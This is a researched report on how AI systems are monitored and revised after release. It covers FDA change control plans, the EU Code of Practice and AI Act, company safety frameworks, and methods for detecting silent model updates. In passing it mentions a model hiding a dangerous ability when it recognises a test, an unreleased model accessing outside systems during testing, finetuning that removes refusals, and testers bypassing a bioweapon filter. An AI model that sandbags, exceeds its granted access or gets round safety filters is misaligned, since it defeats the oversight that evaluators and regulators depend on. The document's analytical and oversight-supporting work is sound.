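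General device law fills part of this gap. American device makers must have procedures for correcting problems, and a rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 requires them to follow ISO 13485, an international quality standard, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. But these duties apply to every kind of device, from bandages to scanners, so they don't set a minimum sensitivity for a hospital alarm.

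The FDA has moved towards more monitoring, so far mostly through proposals. Besides its 2025 request for public comment, it issued a draft guidance the same year that discusses plans for detecting drift after release, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. It has also denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection devices, which point out suspicious areas on medical images, from 510(k) review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 review, interprets the denial as confirming that the FDA prefers change control plans for managing changes after release. The denial keeps a check on new versions but does not establish when an old version has become too poor to use.

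### How many devices have a plan

Few makers of AI devices have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026) reports the results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

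Other researchers got different numbers. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The 2026 radiology review found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The 28 devices from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years across all specialties, so these counts can't all be right if they measure the same thing.

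The share of devices with a plan is uncertain, but even the highest estimate is only one in six. The uncertainty probably comes more from identifying which devices have a plan than from counting all devices. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted an average of 264 authorisations a year from 2023 to 2025, or 792 in total. The radiology review found that the FDA's database and the device's public summary disagreed for nine of its 34 devices, and the researchers had to decide each case by hand.

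Even when a plan exists, the public may not be able to read much of it. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements in the public documents.

| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among the devices with a notification plan, manufacturers planned to inform users through changed labelling or instructions for 70% and through direct correspondence for only 30%, with some devices using both. A hospital that relies on a revised manual may learn of an update late or not at all. It needs a direct message so that it can rerun its fixed test records when the device is updated.

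The radiology review scored public documents on eight points drawn from the FDA's guidance, and the average score was five. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain such triggers, since makers can withhold trade secrets and other confidential information from the public summaries. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will hear of updates. Monitoring thresholds are not on that list, so makers unsurprisingly leave them out, and a hospital that wants to know them will have to ask the maker.

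### Why so few makers have one

Timing is the simplest explanation. The FDA published its final guidance only in December 2024, nearly two years into the three-year period that Dabek and colleagues studied. The jump in radiology plans in 2025 supports this. Growth in the number of devices could account for some of the jump, but probably not all. By Golshani and Joseph's count, about 42% of the AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 date from 2025, compared with 65% of the radiology plans.

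The study of 2024 devices suggests that makers may also be unsure what the FDA wants. This fits a remark by an FDA deputy director, who said before the final guidance came out that people needed more training to apply the plans consistently, according to Citeline's *Future PCCP Training Coming In Finalized Documents, FDA DHCoE Deputy Director Says*. Inexperience alone is a less convincing explanation. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with differing levels of experience could generally get a plan authorised, and concluded that there must be "unidentified barriers".

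Companies that never intend to retrain their models, or that make only small changes, don't need a plan. Others may decide that a plan isn't worth the effort and legal risk. They have to predict the changes they will want and agree on test methods and margins with the FDA, and departing from the plan can put them in breach of the law. A company that updates its device every two years may well be better off with an ordinary review, which usually takes about five months.

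All of these studies relied on FDA databases and public summaries, which don't include a maker's reasons for not applying for a plan. Researchers would have to ask the companies, but later counts can provide some evidence. The share of new devices with plans should keep rising through 2026 and 2027 if timing was the main obstacle, or soon level off if most makers have no need for a plan.

### What recalls and adverse-event reports reveal

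The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had been recalled, 182 times in total. A recall can be a correction, such as a software fix, or a removal from the market. The most common causes of these recalls were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delays or loss of function.

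About 43% of the recalls took place within a year of authorisation. This suggests that many of the faults were present when the device went on sale, or appeared as soon as many hospitals used it, rather than developing through slow drift. The long-run share is probably lower, because roughly a third of the 950 devices had been on the market for less than two years when the study period ended, so any later recalls were not counted. The early recalls are still a good reason for hospitals to monitor a new device most closely in its first year.

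The low share of recalled devices is weak evidence that the rest work well. A recall starts when someone notices a fault and traces it to the device, which is hard if the device fails silently, as with a patient the invented alarm never flagged. The FDA recognises this problem in its appendix, where it asks makers how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event.

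Regulators can't watch every device this closely, so some people want them to choose which ones to watch. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, written for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) proposes extra monitoring only for AI devices that have unpredictable outputs and could do patients meaningful harm. Ordinary device rules would cover the rest. Choosing by possible harm makes sense, because a mistake in a deterioration alarm does more harm than one in software that sorts images. Unpredictability is a less reliable guide. Epic's first sepsis model was a weighted sum of risk factors, so it always gave the same score for the same data, yet it missed most of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

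## European rules and company policies on when documents must be revised

In Europe, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can voluntarily commit to telling a regulator why they consider a model safe enough to sell and listing the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, they must reassess the model. This is a stronger duty than an American device maker has under its change control plan, which it can follow fully without deciding how bad the current version would have to get before it must act.

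### The Code of Practice

This duty comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the chapter's duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, and Meta declined.

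For each such model, a signatory gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The first example of such grounds is that one of the listed conditions has occurred.

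Suppose a company argues that its chatbot is safe to sell because a filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. The company states that this argument fails if testers get past the filter in more than 3% of attempts in a monthly test. If testers succeed in 50 of 1,000 attempts in May, or 5%, the company has to update its report, whatever it thinks of the result.

This is a revision trigger because the company stated the condition in advance and must take a specific action when it occurs, whereas an ordinary model card could include the same 5% figure without requiring any action. The company must base any update on a full risk assessment, in which it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.

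Measure 7.6 gives four other examples of grounds for an update:

- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or are about to.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate, for instance because the tests do not reflect real use or much better tests now exist.

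Some of these grounds are broader than a company might like. A near miss at a competitor can count if its model is similar to the company's. The last ground would apply if researchers showed that a model had hidden a dangerous ability because it recognised the test.

### How much depends on the word "material"

The Code sets no numerical threshold for a material change. If the invented company had written "the filter becomes materially less effective" instead of "more than 3%", and the share of attacks that succeed rose from 1% to 5%, it could argue that the filter still stopped nearly all attacks. A critic could reply that five times as many now succeed. Both statements are true, and the company is the first to decide which matters more.

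The Code lets a company meet Measure 7.2 with conditions so vague that nobody can tell when they have occurred. The other four grounds for revision still apply to that company, but each also depends on judgement. The drafters could have required each company to set its own numerical threshold. They could hardly have set one for every model, because a failure rate that is tolerable in a filter against insults would be far too high in one against biological weapons.

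The AI Office provides the main check because it receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law, and can object to a vague condition before anything goes wrong. Reviewing these conditions takes skilled staff. In their 2025 statement, the people who led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they worried that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

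### Deadlines and lighter tests

| Event | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It releases a model | Give the AI Office a Model Report | By release |
| It deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update | Finish a full assessment and update the report | Before the changed model reaches the market |
| Another ground for an update appears | The same | Within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of it |
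| Six months pass | Send an updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| It confirms an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Five business days |

A company can deliver a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The company must then send an interim report without delay. This report must include the justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail, so the conditions that would trigger a revision are documented even while the other paperwork is unfinished.

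The strictest deadline covers changes that the company controls, which is sensible because the company can postpone them. The weakest covers surprises, and the model can stay on sale while the company investigates one. The five-business-day limit offers little protection in that case because it runs from the day the company confirms the update, so a company could investigate for four months and still meet it.

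A company can skip the six-monthly report if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model under criteria in the Code. The first exception is the most doubtful, because a scheduled review is useful mainly for finding problems that nobody has noticed, and these can develop even when the model stays the same, for example because users have found something new to do with it. The company would still have to react to any change in use it knew about.

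Full assessments are expensive, so companies also run lighter tests between them. Measure 1.2 calls for these tests at "trigger points", which a company can define by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model or which tools it can use. The invented company might run an automated hacking test every time it connects its chatbot to a new tool. A company has to describe and justify its trigger points in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages such risks. Reaching a trigger point only requires a lighter test, but if the result is worrying, the company has to investigate more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

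Under Measure 1.3, a signatory also reviews its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company is no longer following it. The review has to record each time the company broke the framework, and why. Both the framework and the Model Reports carry a version number, a date and a log of how and why they changed.

Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which start when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. An initial report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update the report at least every four weeks. According to the recitals, reporting is not an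 admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the concern that keeping records creates legal risk, although a victim's family could still use the report in court.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The Code doesn't apply to the invented hospital alarm because the alarm is not a general-purpose model. The alarm would probably count as a high-risk system under the AI Act because it is a medical device. The high-risk category also includes AI for listed purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring.

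Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that describe the system's limitations. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. The figure of 62% for dialysis patients would therefore belong in the alarm's instructions. The provider must also write technical documentation for the authorities and keep it up to date.

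Article 72 covers monitoring after release. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission's guide to the current text, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies with the law. The provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Providers of medical devices can add the required elements to the monitoring plans they must already have under device law.

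Article 72 contains no threshold and no list of actions. The duty to act comes from Article 20, under which a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Monitoring under Article 72 can give the provider such a reason, because providers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. If the instructions for the alarm state 80% sensitivity and monitoring finds 65%, the hospital can argue that the alarm no longer matches its documents. It remains unsettled how large a gap would break the law.

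Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within ten if someone has died. For medical devices, the duty covers only violations of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. On 26 September 2025, the European Commission released draft guidance and a reporting template for consultation (*AI Act*, 2025). The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the guidance as help for both providers and deployers.

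### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as the alarm. The new law did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. But these articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so the articles should have little practical effect until those rules apply.

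The Omnibus also dropped the requirement that the Commission adopt a binding monitoring template by February 2026. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Lawmakers made the change so that providers could design monitoring to suit their own organisation. This may help a company that already monitors its systems well, but it removes the most obvious place to require every provider to state a threshold.

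The treatment of older systems may be the most important change for revision. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. According to the recitals, a single unit sold in time is enough to cover all later units of the same type and model. (If public authorities are the intended users, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

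This rule could discourage improvements. Suppose the maker of the invented alarm starts selling it to private hospitals in Europe in 2027. It can keep selling the same version after August 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties. If it redesigns the model to catch more dialysis patients, it may have to meet all those duties, including a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The maker would therefore save money by leaving a known limitation unfixed. Lawmakers had a fair reason for sparing existing products, and device law still applies to the alarm.

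### When a changed system counts as a new one

Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, the second hospital's alarm would have a different purpose if it began to select patients for early discharge.

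Changes that the provider determined in advance are exempt. For a system that continues to learn after release, the provider must describe these changes in the technical documentation at the time of the first assessment. Like the FDA's change control plans, this exemption permits planned improvements without requiring them.

Someone other than the original provider may modify a general-purpose model, for example by training it further on legal documents. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this person becomes a provider with duties of their own if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model, though this figure is only a guide. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would document its own training data but not the original developer's.

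Compute is easy to count, which makes the rule predictable for small companies, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Further training usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet it can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. A company that did this would use far less than one third of the original compute, so it would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, even though the original Model Report would no longer describe what its customers were using.

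### What prompts a new assessment at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks before the Code existed. All three at first scheduled tests by increases in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. OpenAI's first draft, in 2023, called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's policy at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. These triggers suited models in training but work less well after release, when a model can become more dangerous if given a new tool.

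Anthropic now relies more on scheduled revisions. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, including those that have not changed. Each report must also discuss noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the last one. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. It then has 30 days to publish.

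Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide how to act on it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic must publish the revised policy by the day it takes effect. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its main procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right.

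OpenAI's triggers are events rather than dates. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and does not deploy a model that reaches one until it has built sufficient safeguards. The framework also covers a model already in use if OpenAI significantly changes how it offers the model, for example by letting customers train it further. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

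eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test, which led OpenAI in August 2026 to pause its largest planned training run of a certain kind and begin preparing another version of the framework. The pause showed that OpenAI would stop work after a serious surprise, but people inside the company had to decide on the spot how to respond.

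The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also relies mainly on events to trigger reviews. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews the case for its safety before releasing it, and has extended this review to some large internal deployments. This is a strong check on new models, but a weaker one on a model that has been on sale for a year and that customers have learned to use in riskier ways.

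### State laws in the United States

Two American states have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

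New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under the agreed amendments, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

Neither law specifies where a company must set its thresholds. Under California's, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of a company's published framework, so a company that expects to miss one of its own deadlines has a reason to change the deadline first. The duty to publish a justification makes this more embarrassing but doesn't forbid it.

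Companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses the requirements of SB 53 outside its scaling policy. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a document about specific regulatory obligations, and the framework has its own sections on updating and assessment. To learn whether a company must reassess a model, readers now have to read both documents and work out which promises a regulator could enforce.

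### Companies that revise their own triggers

Anthropic's policy has the best public record of how such rules change. The company has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and usually marks what changed from the previous one.

One early change was to the three-month limit for evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it then extended the limit to six months. It explained that the short interval led to rushed tests, which might not bring out everything a model could do. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, since a hurried test can make a model look safer than it is, but the company still doubled the time allowed after finding its own rule inconvenient.

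In the same revision, Anthropic weakened its rule for models that could act autonomously at a certain level. Reaching that level had automatically required stronger safeguards. Under the new rule, it prompted further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards, but Anthropic no longer had to put them in place. The company had concluded that the abilities it originally described did not justify them. It may well have been right, because it had set the first threshold with little evidence.

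The threshold for AI that automates AI research has been harder to settle. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Under the current definition, one way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In the July revision, Anthropic specified that a constant or slowing overall pace does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

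AI could double the speed of research without meeting the new threshold. In a hypothetical case, progress would have fallen to half its usual speed because other improvements were running out, but AI researchers doubled it back to normal. Anthropic reasons that a constant pace isn't the runaway acceleration it wants to detect. The definition is coherent, but a company that was already finding it hard to rule out the old threshold has an obvious interest in the new one, and outsiders can't tell from the change log whether the revision changed the conclusion for any model.

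The February rewrite drew the most criticism because it changed what Anthropic had promised. The earlier policy committed the company to keep its models' risks acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports a similar clause at OpenAI, which may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase.

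This argument is strongest for a decision to stop developing models altogether. It gives much less reason to loosen a duty to test a model or report the results, because a company can do both while it keeps competing. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference, since the rewrite added regular Risk Reports while relaxing the commitments about safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because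 a warning in the text protects the company from the charge that it broke its own rules but doesn't help someone who took a job there because of the promise.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, leaves open whether the rewrite will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI thinks that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it notes that the new reports still depend largely on self-reporting, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

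There is a good case for flexibility about the content of a threshold, because the first thresholds were partly guesses. The case is weaker for flexibility about who approves a change and when. A bank has to explain each exception to its regulator, whereas Anthropic's board only needs to consult the trust. Companies could make a revision more credible by applying the old definition alongside the new one for a while, as the hospital did with its changed threshold, and publishing both results in their next two reports.

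## Linking the documents to the system that is running

A rule requiring a company to retest a changed model works only if somebody can tell that the model has changed. A register has the same weakness. If the provider changed the hypothetical hospital alarm but kept the same version number, a hospital would have no reason to doubt the register's figure of 62% for dialysis patients and would go on using it.

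Such changes are easiest to make in a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers while customers reach it over the internet through an interface called an API. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users get and nobody has publicly disclosed it. ("Material" is as hard to pin down here as in the European Code of Practice.)

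### What can change under an unchanged name

Suppose the hospital also pays for a hosted language model that summarises discharge letters, and its register has an entry on summaries that leave out an allergy. Any of the changes below could make that entry wrong, even if the model's name stays the same.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on the summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | The provider trains the model further | Allergies go missing more often, or less often |
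| Numerical precision | The host stores the weights with fewer digits to save money | Occasional errors in doses |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | A new line asks for shorter answers | The allergy list disappears |
| Filters | A stricter filter blocks text about drugs | No summaries for patients on opioids |
| Retrieval | The system looks up drugs in a different database | Unfamiliar brand names |
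| Routing | Software sends short requests to a cheaper model | Short letters get worse summaries |
| Tools | The model loses its calculator | Wrong daily totals |

Some changes happen without the provider's approval or knowledge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt because of rogue employees or a bad update. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model. A disclosure rule would not have helped until the company noticed the problem.

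The system also depends on which company hosts the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure puts a content filter around OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. They also compared two hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), and found that Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the model but Groq does not. A hospital that tests a model at one host and then buys it from another may therefore be using a different system from the one it tested.

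### Aliases, snapshots and content hashes

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that may point to different snapshots over time. Customers who use an alias get improvements without editing their software, but a test result filed under an alias may describe a model that is no longer available.

One such alias was deepseek-chat, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records ten updates to the model behind it between May 2024 and December 2025. The first raised the share of replies in valid JSON, a format that other programs can read, from 78% to 85% in DeepSeek's own tests. A customer's register that still listed a 22% failure rate would have overstated the problem, and another update could have made a different entry understate one. In April 2026 the company pointed the alias at yet another model, V4 Flash, and announced that it would discontinue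 the name in July.

Even a name that looks like a version can be an alias. In April 2026, deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview model, and from 31 July it referred to a retrained one. Since 10 September, DeepSeek has been temporarily sending requests for that name to V4.1 Flash. Tencent Cloud, which also hosts the model, told customers it would keep the preview under that name after DeepSeek's July update so that it could validate the new version first. So for a time, the same name referred to different models at the two companies. Both announced what they were doing, but a register entry that gave only the model's name would still be ambiguous.

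Some providers promise not to change the model behind an ID. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* makes this promise for as long as the ID exists. The promise doesn't cover the aliases Anthropic accepts for some earlier models, but customers can look up the ID an alias currently stands for with the request described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*. Newer IDs are easy to mistake for aliases because they contain no date, so Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that they are pinned snapshots too.

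A content hash, a short code that software calculates from a file, is more precise than a name because changing even one character of the file changes the code. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps the old ones available, so a tester who writes down the hash can later request exactly the same files. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that offers this. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, because they can't recalculate the hash from the model's answers. The hash also covers only the files used to calculate it, so it would stay the same if someone placed a new filter in front of the model.

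For the discharge letters, the hospital could record the host, the snapshot, the date of the test and its own settings, and keep a hashed copy of its instructions to the model. These records would at least show whether a later change came from the hospital.

### What nine providers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, using 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety tests. They also scored seven hosts on four questions about deployment. One researcher did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and the other audited the evidence after the scoring. This is weaker than having two people score independently, but the evidence is public, so anyone can dispute a score.

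The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points (44%), with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more useful than the total, which includes points for conveniences such as a machine-readable change log alongside more important matters.

| What an outsider can find | Providers, of nine |
|---|---|
| A version or date in the model's name | 9 |
| Quantitative safety results | 7 |
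| Documentation of how to select a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety tests | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can select a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't connect the two sets of names, so a customer can't tell which snapshot produced the scores.

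Anthropic is the only provider that names the tested snapshot, and it only partly earned the point for doing so. Some of its results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is sensible for a safety test because it makes the model look more dangerous, but those results don't describe the model that customers use.

Abraham and Bucknall apply a demanding standard in the last row. They score it zero because nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's promise that a model's ID is fixed, or check that the same filters and instructions surround the model. A customer who trusts that promise can still match the ID to the system card. A hospital might reasonably accept the promise, as it accepts a drug maker's label, but a regulator investigating the company would want more evidence.

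The scorecard measures only public disclosure. A provider could keep a perfect internal record of every change and receive no points for it. The low scores therefore show only that outsiders can't find out whether providers change their models carelessly.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Outsiders can also look for changes by testing the model themselves. In the best-known early attempt, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. GPT-4 did worse in June at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that ran without edits. Many users who already suspected OpenAI of quietly weakening the model took the paper as proof.

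Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" would score 0%, although neither could do the task. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the two were about equally bad at the task. In the coding task, the June version added explanatory text around its programs, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the programs were correct.

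The objection is right about ability, but a change in behaviour can do just as much damage to a customer. If a company's software runs the model's reply directly as a program, one added sentence of explanation will break it. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explains that when a behaviour a developer has come to trust changes without notice, the whole application starts to malfunction. A register should therefore include behaviour that other software depends on, even if it has nothing to do with the model's ability.

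### How outsiders detect a change

A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary even when the model has not changed, so testers send the same prompts many times on two dates and compare the full sets of answers. To find out whether a difference could be due to chance, they can use a permutation test, which pools the answers from both dates, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and measures the difference each time. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

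*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind that sends 800 short requests per check. The researchers tested it on a model they hosted, changing one thing at a time. The monitor detected a different model family, a newer version, different serving software and lower numerical precision each at the next hourly check, but took 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. They then monitored several hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2 in November 2025. The monitor signalled no change at Moonshot, the model's maker, but signalled one at nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra.

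With 800 requests per check, frequent monitoring of many models gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues reduced the number to 15 with a method called B3IT, which uses prompts that leave the model almost undecided between two first words:

1. Software sends very short random prompts to the model, three times each, with the randomness setting at zero. Most prompts give the same first token every time. The software keeps those that don't.
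2. It sends five of these prompts 50 times each and records how often each first token appears.
3. At each later check, it sends the five prompts three times each and asks for only one token in reply.
4. For each prompt, it adds up the differences between the old and new shares of each token and halves the sum. It then averages the five results.
5. If the average reaches a threshold, it signals a change.

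The method is sensitive because even a tiny change to the weights can break a near-tie. Suppose the model used to begin its reply with "The" half the time and "A" the other half. After a little more training, "The" is slightly ahead and wins every time. The distance is

½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5.

An unchanged model would also give three identical tokens for one such prompt a quarter of the time, so the method uses five prompts. If the prompts are independent, all five will each give three identical tokens by chance in one of every 4⁵ = 1,024 checks on average. That is about one false alarm every three years with daily checks, or eight or nine a year with hourly checks. In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues checked daily and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

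B3IT was tested on nine small open-weight models that had been altered by known amounts, through further training, deleted weights or added noise. It reached an AUROC of 0.90, meaning the probability that a changed model shows a larger distance than an unchanged one. This is not the share of changes detected, which depends on the threshold. The AUROC was still 0.87 after a single step of further training, the smallest amount tested. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best rival method that uses only the model's answers needed $67 a year to reach an AUROC of 0.88.

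The live test covered 53 endpoints (each is one model at one host) for 23 days, and eight changed. The host's public log confirmed one case, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The causes of the others are less certain. The researchers found no suitable prompts for 22% of the 131 endpoints they searched, so the method can't be used everywhere.

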